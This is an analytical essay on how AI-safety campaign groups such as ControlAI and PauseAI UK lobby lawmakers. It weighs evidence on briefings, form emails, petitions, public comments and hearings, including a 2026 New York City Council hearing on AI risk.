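| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs affiliated at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policy | About 50 MPs signed open letters | About 3 years | None formally |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors signed | About 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters pledged | About 12 months | Unknown |
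| Results UK, global poverty | More than 375 lawmakers joined parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, climate law | 412 MPs signed a motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

According to the assessment, ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate of the campaigns studied, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The assessment's figures are about 94 signatures a year for ControlAI, 87 for the People's Pledge and 45 for Zero Hour.

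ControlAI's lead depends on counting signatories who are not MPs. Only about 46 of its signatories are MPs, or some 35 a year. That is the same rate as Zero Hour's and well under half that of the People's Pledge, whose total consists entirely of MPs. Peers still matter because they can amend bills and hold debates, but the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures have no vote at Westminster, where binding regulation of AI would have to pass.

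Comparing campaigns of different lengths also makes ControlAI look better. The supporters who are easiest to persuade tend to sign first, so a campaign's first sixteen months will usually look better than another's average over five or forty years. A fairer test would compare the first sixteen months of each campaign.

The two campaigns also asked for different commitments. The assessment rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment and describes signing a parliamentary motion, as MPs did for the Big Ask, as essentially adding one's name to a list. Signing ControlAI's statement is also adding one's name to a list. Signing a warning about superintelligence probably takes more nerve than signing a motion on climate change, but how much more is a matter of judgement, and the assessment's judgement favours ControlAI.

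Both authors have reason to be sympathetic to ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Much of the data came from ControlAI, which could comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism. But the eight campaigns they chose for comparison were all well known and fairly successful, and most began with advantages that ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum before it launched. When ControlAI began, by the authors' count, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

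ControlAI has done well for a small organisation with an unfamiliar cause. The assessment goes further and calls additional funding for ControlAI's lawmaker outreach one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A comparison of signature rates can't support that claim, because nobody knows whether signatures lead to a law, or how many it would take. A list of supporters can also shrink before anyone uses it. The Conservative Environment Network's list fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

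### PauseAI UK's smaller record

PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year in total. It proposed and helped to organise a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber where MPs discuss subjects without making law. The group sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted parts of some speeches. Joseph Miller believes that Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam used the group's notes.

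Another event shows why attendance figures are useful. In October 2025 PauseAI UK screened Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, a failed Californian AI safety bill, in Parliament. The group first reported that the screening had helped inform MPs and peers about AI legislation. When a commenter asked how many had come, Miller recalled two MPs, one peer and four or five staff.

PauseAI UK's clearest achievement is that Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, tabled one of its amendments to the cyber security bill. In written evidence on the bill in January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026) proposed that the national team handling cyber incidents should pass technical details to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours whenever an incident materially involved machine learning. The tabled amendment was almost certainly amendment 6, printed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber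 Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which repeats this proposal nearly word for word, including the 72-hour deadline.

This is unusually good evidence of influence, because a politician may independently reach the same opinion as a campaigner but is very unlikely to propose the same subclause by chance. However, Amendment 6 got no further than NC12. It was part of the same debate on 16 June, and MPs did not vote on it.

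The two groups' work also overlaps. PauseAI UK had given notes for the December debate to Lake and Mohamed, who co-sponsored NC12. Two months before Sobel tabled his clause, PauseAI UK had named the lack of a safe way to shut down compromised AI systems as the bill's most important weakness in its evidence. ControlAI has the stronger claim to credit for NC12 because it advised on the drafting, but some co-sponsors may have been ready to sign because PauseAI UK had reached them first.

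### What experiments add

No one has randomly assigned lawmakers to receive a briefing on AI, so the best evidence about access and persuasion comes from other subjects. In a 2016 field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked congressional offices to meet with local supporters who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these supporters were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff were more likely to meet with them when the office knew. Volunteers at a lobby day come as constituents, so they should expect to meet junior staff more often than donors would, however well they prepare.

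Meeting lawmakers may not be enough to persuade them either. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran experiments on lobbying in two American state legislatures and found null effects. This is a reason not to treat ControlAI's 48.5% as a measure of persuasion, since some signatories might already have agreed with the statement. Briefings on AI could still be useful, because state legislators probably know more about the bills in front of them than most MPs knew about superintelligence in 2024, so a lobbyist would have less new information to give them.

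Surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, are more encouraging. In them, congressional staff say that visits from constituents carry a good deal of weight with undecided members. But staff may not know what influences their bosses, and they have an obvious reason to say that voters' visits matter.

ControlAI could run a better test than any of these, to find out whether briefings change what lawmakers do afterwards. It doesn't need an experiment to show that it caused the signatures on its statement, since hardly anybody would have signed without being asked. It could take the next 160 lawmakers who accept a meeting, brief a random half at once and the rest six months later, and count how many in each half raised superintelligence in a speech or written question during those six months. If 20% of the briefed lawmakers did so and 5% of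 those waiting, a trial of that size would usually detect the difference. It couldn't measure effects on rarer acts such as tabling an amendment, and briefed lawmakers might talk to those still waiting.

### Whether a persuaded lawmaker needs pressure

Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians who accept the case for a pause still won't act until voters demand it. ControlAI's record is a fair test of this claim, because its staff did most of the persuading, with little public involvement.

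The claim that pressure from voters is indispensable is wrong if taken literally. Around 46 MPs signed ControlAI's statement, few of them because of emails from constituents, and Sobel went on to table NC12. The House of Lords is a stronger counterexample, because its members have no constituents and never face an election, yet they signed in about the same numbers as MPs and held two debates. If voter pressure were indispensable, MPs should have waited for it while peers went ahead.

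A more careful version of the claim still stands, because these lawmakers risked little politically. They signed, spoke or sponsored an amendment that had little prospect of passing. Da Rui and Fournes are mainly concerned with acts that use up political capital, and ControlAI has no clear example of one, though the People's Pledge does. In October 2011, when most of the public favoured a referendum on the EU, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for one. Many of them had disliked the EU for years, though, so it's hard to say how much voters influenced their decision to rebel.

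The two influences are also hard to separate in constituent meetings. The three visitors from Oxford gave their MP a policy briefing and reminded the MP that local people cared about the subject, and either could have led the MP to sign. This is useful to campaigners, since one visit supplies both.

Another possible explanation for NC12's failure is that the government can usually outvote backbenchers, even when they are willing to rebel. The best-supported of the three amendments that reached a vote on 16 June won 162 votes and lost by 84. ControlAI's supporters in the Commons make up about 7% of its 650 members. Even if all of them had defied the whips to vote for NC12, it would have needed about 200 more votes, or a minister willing to adopt it.

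## Form emails, phone calls, petitions and personal letters

An email takes a supporter a minute to send, so a group with a big enough mailing list can reach every member of a parliament in an afternoon, while a briefing reaches one lawmaker at a time. According to Andrea Miotti, more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's web tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. A campaign like this works only if the appeal gets supporters to write who otherwise wouldn't have, and if the messages change what lawmakers do. Researchers have tested both steps in other campaigns, and they have much better evidence for the first than for the second.

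### What happens to a message

Lawmakers read little of their mail. In a typical congressional office, junior staff check that the sender lives in the district, record the subject and the sender's position, and group identical messages so they can answer them all with one standard reply. The lawmaker may see only a tally, perhaps with a few letters that staff found unusual.

Congressional staff can count emails with little typing, but they have to enter phone calls by hand. In the survey behind LegBranch's *Managing constituent correspondence*, 95% of congressional offices recorded every letter and email, and 79% recorded phone calls. Only 9% recorded Facebook messages and 6% recorded Twitter messages, so offices will rarely count a post that tags a senator.

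Messages from outside the district are often wasted too. Faunalytics' *ASPCA Legislative Alerts Study Interview Analysis* (2014), a study of how American state legislators treat messages about animal welfare, found that many offices, though not most, immediately throw away mail from non-constituents. Action tools avoid this problem by matching each user to the right representative.

British MPs also deal mainly with their own constituents, and usually answer them. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) cites an experiment in which 91% of emails to MPs got a reply. A reply is weak evidence of influence, though, because an assistant can paste in the party's position without the MP thinking about the subject.

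A message stands out more when the office gets less mail. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a member of the US Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps receives 3,000 today. At that current volume, twenty emails about AI would be under 1% of a week's contacts. A New Hampshire state legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so twenty emails might stand out more than anything else the legislator receives that month.

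### The action tools

ControlAI's page lets visitors send either a prepared letter or a message of their own. PauseAI's email builder produces a form letter that the sender can customise. Da Rui and Fournes say that sending an email through PauseAI's Activoice takes under a minute. That is too short to compose an argument, so many users presumably send something close to the supplied text.

ControlAI's prepared letter discusses the risk of extinction in general and doesn't mention a particular bill, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. This suits ControlAI's main aim of making lawmakers aware of the danger, but it also gives a lawmaker's office nothing to do except note that a constituent is worried about AI.

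The total of 160,000 messages overstates the size of the campaign, which is better measured by the 30,000 people who sent them. Each person sent about five messages on average, probably in part because an American has two senators and a representative, so one visit to the page can produce three messages. Even if all 30,000 people had been American, that would be about 70 in each congressional district over fourteen months, or little more than one a week.

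### Getting supporters to write

The best test of a mass appeal comes from the People's Vote, the main British campaign for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. In July 2019 it selected 119,362 supporters whose MPs hadn't backed a referendum and who hadn't yet used the "Write to your MP" tool on its website. It randomly divided them into five equal groups. Four groups got versions of an email asking them to write to their MPs. The fifth got no email, but its members could still find the tool on the website.

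About 3.4% of the people who got an email wrote to their MP, most of them within three days, compared with 0.1% of the control group. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues subtracted the control group's 29 writers from the other groups' 3,373 and reported a gain of 3,344 emails to 346 MPs. But the other groups combined were four times the size of the control group. Adjusting for that, the gain was closer to 3,260, or about nine emails per MP.

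The researchers could see only the emails sent through the campaign's tool, so some of these supporters might have written anyway by another route. They checked WriteToThem, a popular independent site for contacting MPs, and found no matching fall in its use. One of the four researchers worked for the campaign at the time. But the team had registered its plan in advance, and the gap between the groups is so wide that I think bias is unlikely to explain it.

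Some versions of the email told supporters that their MP had failed to back a referendum, and others warned that time was running out. Neither addition changed the average response, although past donors wrote more often when they learned that their MP disagreed with them.

Personal appeals can work better than standard ones. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with 3,750 members of a healthcare group. Of the members who got a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge, compared with 8.9% of those whose email mentioned their past contact with the group and 11% of those whose email quoted their own earlier words. An AI safety group could ask new volunteers why they joined and quote their answers in later emails.

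Appeals to fear are riskier. In two experiments that Magee also describes, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline added a paragraph to an environmental group's email on how climate change threatened the reader's food supply or health. Readers became more supportive of environmental action but signed 15% and 13% fewer petitions. This should worry groups whose central message is that everyone may die. The evidence isn't decisive, since applications to PauseAI rose fastest in the most frightening weeks of 2026. But for people already on a mailing list, a reason to think that writing will help may be more useful than another reason to be afraid.

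ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain, according to lgonza and the co-author. If the 50,000 British subscribers responded at the same rate as People's Vote supporters, one mailing would produce about 1,700 emails. They had sent over 10,000 by May 2026, or about six mailings' worth. Most supporters won't send an email, even for a cause they have publicly endorsed. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters but produced only 10,315 emails to candidates.

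### Whether messages change votes

Daniel Bergan worked on both of the experiments that measured how legislators voted after hearing from constituents. In the first, a New Hampshire coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces asked supporters to email a random subset of 120 state legislators. Those legislators received about three emails each on average. The emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points, according to *Seeking Policy Impact* (Bergan, 2023).

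*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) repeated the test with phone calls, in an experiment on 148 Michigan legislators and a bill that would require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each targeted legislator over two weeks, and none to the control group. Targeted legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

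*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) found that 65 calls to a state legislator worked no better than 22. It suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most subjects that a few calls are enough. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra calls, but a group with 65 callers would probably do better to spread them over three legislators than to have them all call one.

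These effects are large for so little work, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. If the New Hampshire legislators were split into two equal groups, chance could have moved the raw difference by up to 18 points in either direction, so the true effect may be far below 20 points. Each experiment also covered only one bill, on a subject that got little publicity. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-known or polarising issues.

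A third experiment helps explain why a few messages might matter. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion, according to the abstract that Washington Monthly quotes. Legislators often don't know what their voters think, and some change course when they find out. But experienced politicians know that an email campaign, unlike a poll of the whole district, represents only the people who were willing to write.

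Michigan is probably the better guide to Britain for AI groups. A Michigan House district has about 90,000 people, nearly as many as a British constituency, so twenty messages might have an effect on an MP, as they did on legislators there. But British MPs are under much stronger pressure to vote with their party, and there is usually no AI bill for them to vote on.

Congress is harder to influence. *Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the two experiments and estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The author describes the evidence as weak, and the congressional figure comes mostly from scaling up by population. ControlAI's 160,000 messages were split between two countries, and most of them probably didn't concern a bill. If they had all gone to Congress about the same bill, they would have had a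 7% or 8% chance of changing the result, according to the model.

### Form letters against personal ones

Congressional staff say that personal messages have more influence than form letters. *Writing Your Representatives* summarises a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation in which senior staff ranked visits above individual messages, followed by lobbyists and then form messages, though most said that even form messages had some influence. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a study in which 88% of staff said that personalised emails sway their lawmaker, although only 19% of those staff said the emails had a lot of influence. The foundation has since grown more sceptical of mass emails, and its *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reports a clear trend of identical emails becoming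 less effective.

Fewer than fifty personal messages may be enough to get an office to consider a request, according to interviews and polls of legislators and staff reported in *Talking to Congress*, another Effective Altruism Forum post. State offices seem to have similar preferences, and Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* adds that rural legislators especially like phone calls and visits.

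As with constituent visits, this is only what staff say about their own offices.

The political scientist John Cluverius attributes the decline of the form email to its low cost. A lawmaker who received a hundred letters once knew that a hundred people cared enough to write and buy stamps. Ten thousand emails now cost a campaign about as much as a hundred, so lawmakers can infer little from the number about how much anyone cares. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (Cluverius 2017), a survey of state legislators, found that sending more messages made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the cause on obscure ones. In the Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'*, Cluverius says that a flood of emails can look like a fake grassroots campaign.

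The evidence conflicts on whether the number of messages matters. Faunalytics' interviews found a clear relationship, with more messages having more impact, while the Michigan votes showed none. I would give the Michigan result the most weight because it comes from actual votes. It suggests that campaigners should worry less about how many messages they send in total and more about how many lawmakers receive any.

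The experiments also give some reason to think that form letters can work. The New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form letters, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, though Bergan doesn't specify. The Michigan callers had just heard a script suggesting that they give their name and urge a yes vote. So the only tests that measured votes may have found large effects from formulaic messages. This needn't contradict Cluverius, because an office that gets three emails about a bill has no reason to batch or distrust them. The same text may work well in such small numbers but badly when an office gets hundreds of copies in a week.

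Advice on what to put in a personal letter also differs. Cluverius says legislators have experts to explain policy and want to know how it affects the writer's own life. Bergan tested citing research instead, by having local officials across the United States read a made-up email about the minimum wage. The officials thought less of writers who disagreed with them. But summarising and citing a study made a writer seem better informed, more so than only claiming to have read a lot, and had no detectable drawback.

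For AI, I think Bergan's advice is the better starting point. Many lawmakers have no staff who follow superintelligence, and constituents can't draw on personal experience when they write about extinction. Someone losing their job to AI can tell the kind of story Cluverius recommends, but it supports a different demand. Lightly editing a form letter may not be enough. *The Case Against Mass E-mails*, a study of edited form emails to the US Environmental Protection Agency, found that very few added relevant information.

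### Emails and meetings compared

lgonza and the co-author credit the 10,000 British emails with roughly five to ten signatures on ControlAI's statement. That works out at between 1,000 and 2,000 emails per signature. ControlAI's staff win a signature from about half the unconvinced lawmakers they meet, or one for every two meetings.

A thousand emails may take less work than two meetings. At a minute each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take volunteers 17 to 33 hours. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament for sixteen months and held some 160 meetings. That is about six and a half working days of staff time per meeting and about two and a half weeks per signature. These figures are too high, since the same staff also worked on debates and the kill switch amendment. The email estimate leaves out the time spent building the tool and recruiting 50,000 subscribers, so it is too low.

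A donor could not rely on either figure to predict the cost of more signatures. ControlAI supplied the data for both, and attributing signatures to emails is guesswork. An MP who has heard from a dozen constituents may be more willing to accept ControlAI's invitation to meet, and a signature that follows is then credited to the meeting. ControlAI's website claims that messages from the public helped win over more than 100 lawmakers, at least ten times as many as the assessment attributes to emails alone. Both claims could be true if emails often make lawmakers more receptive but rarely secure a signature on their own. ControlAI could test this by asking subscribers in a random half of constituencies to write to their MPs before its next round of invitations, then comparing how many MPs in each half accept.

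The direct effect still looks small compared with the effects in the experiments. Spread evenly over 650 MPs, 10,000 emails would be about fifteen each, which is more than the New Hampshire legislators got and not far short of the smallest number of contacts tested in Michigan. An effect of 12 points would have won over 78 MPs. The emails were surely not spread evenly, and some may have gone to other politicians, but I think the effect was smaller mainly because the MPs were asked to sign a statement rather than vote on a bill. A legislator has to vote one way or the other, and an undecided one may as well side with the only constituents who called. An MP doesn't have to sign a statement, so one who is mildly persuaded can send a friendly reply and do nothing more.

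### Petitions and open letters

Signing a petition takes even less effort than sending an email. In Britain, the government replies in writing to any petition on Parliament's website that collects 10,000 signatures. At 100,000, a committee of MPs considers it for debate. These debates normally take place in Westminster Hall.

Both thresholds are high for an AI group. If ControlAI emailed its 50,000 British subscribers and 11% signed, the best rate in Han's experiment, the petition would have 5,500 signatures, too few to qualify for a reply. If all 50,000 signed, it would be halfway to a debate. Early signatures attract later ones. Magee describes an experiment on the website Change.org that randomly varied the number of signatures displayed on 400 petitions. Those that appeared more popular gained more signatures, but the effect was modest.

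PauseAI UK obtained a Westminster Hall debate by working with sympathetic MPs, which suggests that a petition is more work for the same result. Even a huge petition doesn't guarantee more than a debate. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues mention the record six million people who petitioned Parliament in 2019 to cancel Britain's departure from the EU. MPs debated it, the government refused, and Britain left the following January. A petition's main value to a small group may be the email addresses it collects, because the group can later ask those people to do something harder.

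An open letter's influence depends more on who signs it than on how many people do. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, from which PauseAI took its name, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading company stopped. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It made no demands, but ControlAI's parliamentary statement opens by citing it, and lobbyists can show sceptical MPs who signed it.

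Narrower requests, such as those in PauseAI UK's letters on liability and to Google DeepMind, at least let outsiders check whether the recipient did as asked.

### The Big Ask

Campaigners often cite the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched with the musician Thom Yorke in May 2005, as evidence that mass letters can produce a law. The campaign called for a law requiring Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate change bill eighteen months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008. No other country had a binding national climate law at the time.

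Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite research in which Carter and Childs credit the campaign with a pivotal role in winning parliamentary support. The order of events is consistent with that. MPs received an average of about 310 letters each, many times the number that seemed to matter in Michigan, and the letters made a specific request that an MP could grant in a minute. But even if the letters produced every signature on the motion, it took at least 485 letters per signature.

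Other things were also pushing the government towards a bill. More than 100 organisations joined the wider climate coalition, and Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was competing with Labour for green voters and backed a bill before the government announced one. A few weeks before the announcement, the Treasury's Stern Review warned that ignoring climate change would cost far more than dealing with it. The Act passed almost unanimously, so letters can hardly have decided the final vote. If they made a difference, they did so earlier, by persuading both parties that a bill would be popular and giving them a particular one to adopt.

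Comparing MPs who got many letters with MPs who got few wouldn't settle whether the letters worked, because a constituency with many environmentalists is likely both to send more letters and to elect a sympathetic MP. I suspect the campaign made the law stronger and got it passed sooner, but the country would probably have passed some kind of climate law within a few years anyway. AI groups can't yet assume that their governments are likely to pass an AI law without a campaign.

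The Big Ask is also famous because it succeeded. Zero Hour, another climate campaign, has used the same method since 2020, with more than 75,000 registered supporters pressing their representatives to back its Climate and Nature Bill. It has won over nearly twice as many lawmakers as ControlAI has, but its bill has not passed.

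## Public comments and testimony at hearings

Some procedures require officials to consider what the public submits, whereas a lawmaker's office can ignore a letter. A US federal agency making a binding rule must publish a draft, accept comments and answer the significant ones. Legislatures have no duty to answer anyone, but they hold hearings where invited witnesses speak at length and members of the public usually get a minute or two. Volunteers can take part in both processes without knowing anyone in government.

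### Proposed rules and requests for information

Anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule through a government website, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency then publishes the final rule with its reasons, including replies to significant comments. A significant comment is, roughly, one whose point would require changing the rule if it were true.

An agency that leaves such a point unanswered can lose in court. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) probably hadn't adequately answered one objection. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

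AI campaigners have had few federal rules to comment on. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report regularly on their largest training runs and their safety tests. In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based.

A request for information comes earlier in the process, before the agency has a draft, and carries less legal weight. The agency asks questions but doesn't have to answer the replies or explain why it rejected them. Replies are therefore easier to ignore, but they may influence a plan before officials have committed to it.

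The White House issued a request of this kind in February 2025 for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 responses. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, asked for mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control. The July plan aimed to speed up American AI development and contained no moratorium. It supported research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, which many safety researchers wanted. Nobody outside the White House can tell whether any of the responses led the plan to support this research.

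### Speaking to a committee

Only invited witnesses speak at hearings of the US Congress, though others can submit written statements. State and city hearings are more open. In California, a few main witnesses on each side of a bill speak for several minutes, and everyone else lines up to give their name, organisation and position on the bill. A volunteer who travelled to Sacramento to support a bill could therefore add little more than they could have by phone.

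The New York City Council lets people sign up to testify in person, by Zoom or by phone, and accepts written testimony until 72 hours after a hearing ends. Speaking slots are short and often come late in the hearing. At an October 2024 hearing on the city's use of AI, Christopher Leon Johnson spoke for 154 seconds, nearly two hours in, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Christopher Leon Johnson on Artificial Intelligence in City Agencies* (2024). He asked for more testing and public education, and also suggested AI candidates for the council.

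British parliamentary committees rely more on written evidence. A committee publishes a call for evidence, anyone can respond, and the committee may invite some respondents to speak. The best example of what a small group can achieve through this process is PauseAI UK's evidence on the cyber security bill, which led to Iqbal Mohamed's amendment. The group had given him a specific proposal that needed little further drafting.

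### California and New York State

Activists can get a more prominent role in a California hearing by sponsoring a bill, which means helping to draft it and usually supplying its main witnesses. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 and its successor, SB 53, in 2025.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who drew on the experts' report. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

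California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill's supporters had more success with SB 53, which had weaker requirements and drew on an expert report. Two bills are too few to show how much testimony matters, but they do show that a committee may not be the main obstacle.

New York's RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The state senate's technology committee took testimony on high-risk uses of AI the next month, too late to influence her decision (New York State Senate, *Public Hearing*, 2026).

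That hearing did leave a useful record. *Hearing Report*, by the committee's chair (Gonzalez, 2026), summarises the evidence of six panels, with advocates and community representatives last. Industry got nine pages and the community representatives six. Staff drafting the next bill can consult those six pages, but they would have trouble finding a record of a phone call from January.

### The New York City hearing of 5 October 2026

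Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, called all 51 members to a hearing on the risks of AI. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists the hearing at just over ten hours, with 106 speakers.

Three former employees of AI companies spoke first. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had alarmed many people in September, testified at Menin's request. He asked for "some kind of slowdown" in developing the most advanced models, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He thought kill switches, which the council was considering, might help in the short term but would probably not be enough.

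Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wanted more transparency and slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Asked about competition with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that AI with the wrong goals could become a more powerful adversary than China.

Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta then testified under oath. Menin said the first three had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

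Menin asked each company for a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and none gave one. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was acceptable. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), she added that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's statement about training may be the most useful of the day for campaigners, since they can quote it the next time OpenAI trains a more powerful model.

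OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also supported various safeguards, including outside evaluators, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for regulation, so the hearing may not have changed their positions.

Outside groups had to wait to speak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy nonprofit, sent a lawyer to talk about harms that AI is already causing. The video link in EPIC's account (2026) starts about nine hours into the recording, when few reporters were probably still listening.

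The most detailed guide for volunteers came from people who disliked the hearing's focus on extinction. In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), the local Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) Tech Action Working Group explained how to register and suggested topics such as electricity bills, surveillance at work and prices set by algorithms. The group told volunteers they didn't need to be AI experts and should speak from their own experience. A councillor who stayed for all ten hours would therefore have heard at least two different demands, one to slow down the most advanced AI and another to deal with AI's present effects on New Yorkers.

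Neither the whistleblowers nor the volunteers prompted the council's bills. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) covered the legislation ten days before the hearing.

The most ambitious bill would ban the sale or use of certain models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Companies could pay up to $25,000 for each violation, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Other bills would protect whistleblowers, let people sue over harm from AI, and give people 25% of the money the city recovers after their complaints. Coxon and Kokotajlo had asked for the training of new models to be slowed down, but none of the bills would do that, and a city has little power to do it.

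In November the council voted 44–5 to ban businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices, Common Dreams reported in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The ban was separate from the October package, on which the press had reported no vote. The socialists' list of topics included pricing, but Menin sponsored the ban herself, so it would probably have passed without their testimony.

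Coxon probably had more influence before the hearing than during it. He had made AI risk a leading news story in September, and the city council spent a day on it that autumn, which it might not have done otherwise. The testimony could still affect amendments to the bills. BetaNYC has published the full transcript, so researchers can check whether any later amendment matches a witness's request.

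### One good comment or ten thousand copies

Research on federal rulemaking suggests that agencies respond more to detailed arguments than to large numbers of comments. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Steven Balla and colleagues, studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns directed at the EPA between 2012 and 2016. In these campaigns, an organisation gets many people to submit identical or nearly identical text. The paper found that the EPA was less responsive to the campaigns than to other comments.

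Officials have no legal duty to follow the majority of commenters, and if 10,000 people submit the same paragraph, the agency can answer it once. If a single engineer finds five separate mistakes in a proposal, any one that the agency leaves unanswered could give a court a reason to block the rule.

The comparison may make mass campaigns look weaker than they are. Environmental groups tend to mobilise people over the most controversial rules, where an agency has less freedom to give way, and a campaign often asks for something much bigger than a technical correction. An agency could reject such requests for reasons unrelated to how many people made them.

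Businesses usually have an advantage in writing detailed comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between proposal and final version. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted but not what other groups wanted.

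The study can't show why. Companies may have given agencies better information, or officials may have feared their lawsuits. Most of the rules were also obscure, so the public had little reason to take an interest. AI companies would have at least as large an advantage in a rule about training runs, because only they know what their training runs cost and what their safety tests find. A volunteer group with a few machine learning engineers would do better to have them spend a week on one comment than to ask a thousand supporters to submit a template.

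A mass campaign may still work by attracting the attention of politicians. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission received nearly four million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. President Obama then publicly called for strong rules, and the commission adopted them in February 2015. The comments may have mattered mainly by showing Obama that the subject was popular. In 2017, under a new chairman who opposed the rules, the commission repealed them despite receiving about 22 million comments.

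### Volunteers and insiders

Former employees can tell lawmakers things that volunteers can't. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal told witnesses who had worked on AI at OpenAI, Google and Meta that they had seen "firsthand" how the companies handled safety (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Ahead of the New York hearing, Menin similarly credited whistleblowers with the world's knowledge of AI's potential dangers (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

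Such witnesses have also given up something to speak, so a company can't easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to technology. But the lawmakers who invite them are often already sympathetic. Blumenthal had a draft framework for regulating AI before he held his hearing, and Menin already had her bills. An insider's testimony may do more to help politicians persuade their colleagues than to change their own minds.

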